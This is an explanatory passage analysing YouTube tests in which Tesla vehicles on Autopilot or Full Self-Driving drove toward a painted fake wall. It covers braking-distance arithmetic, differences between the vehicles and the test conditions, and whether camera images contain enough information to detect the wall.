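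Rober replied with what he described as raw footage. NDTV reported that he said he did not know why Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the impact, since his feet were not touching the pedals. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames is 0.57 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 10 m. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes about 27 m, or 36 m with a half-second delay. If Autopilot was on until then, the car was already too close to the wall to stop when Autopilot disengaged, so the late disengagement does not explain the crash.

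The comparison between the vehicles is weaker than it appears in the video. The Tesla was a production car with a driver-assistance system, while the Lexus was a test vehicle supplied by Luminar. They differed in software as well as sensors. The video also used several takes, so it cannot establish a success rate for either vehicle.

#### Later repeats

Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test later that month with Full Self-Driving switched on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes runs with two vehicles on a closed course.

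| Test | Vehicle and computer | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
| Paul | Model Y, Hardware 3 | Full Self-Driving 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake on every run |
| Paul | Cybertruck, Hardware 4 | Full Self-Driving 13.2.8 | Stopped by itself on every run |

The Model Y in Paul's test detected the wall only when it was inches away. Carscoops reported Rober's suggestion that the car's ultrasonic parking sensors, not its cameras, might have detected it. A newer software version, 12.6, was available for the car's hardware, but Dnistran did not expect the difference to matter. The Cybertruck, by contrast, displayed an obstacle on its screen well before it reached the wall.

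The vehicle, the cameras and the computer all changed along with the software, so the test doesn't show that the newer software made the difference. MotorBiscuit noted that Paul drove the Cybertruck in the evening, so the light was different too. A printed sky that matches the real one at noon may look too bright or too dark at dusk. The picture also lines up with the real road from only one position, and the Cybertruck's cameras are not in the same place as the Model Y's. Testing both vehicles at the same hour, with some runs using a blank wall and some using no wall, would have separated some of these explanations.

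The Cybertruck's success shows that a vehicle with cameras and no lidar can stop for such a wall. Geometry also suggests that the images contain the information needed to detect the wall in time. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a camera sees a point printed 3 m to the side of the car's path move from 110 to 125 pixels from the centre of the image as the car drives from 41 m to 36 m from the wall. If the point were 100 m away at the start, as it appears to be in the picture, it would move only to about 116 pixels. At 40 mph the car covers those 5 m in 0.28 seconds, and at 36 m it can still just stop before the wall.

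Lidar makes the measurement easier, but a car that braked only when both its lidar and its camera system detected an obstacle would still hit the wall, because the camera system would classify the wall as open road.
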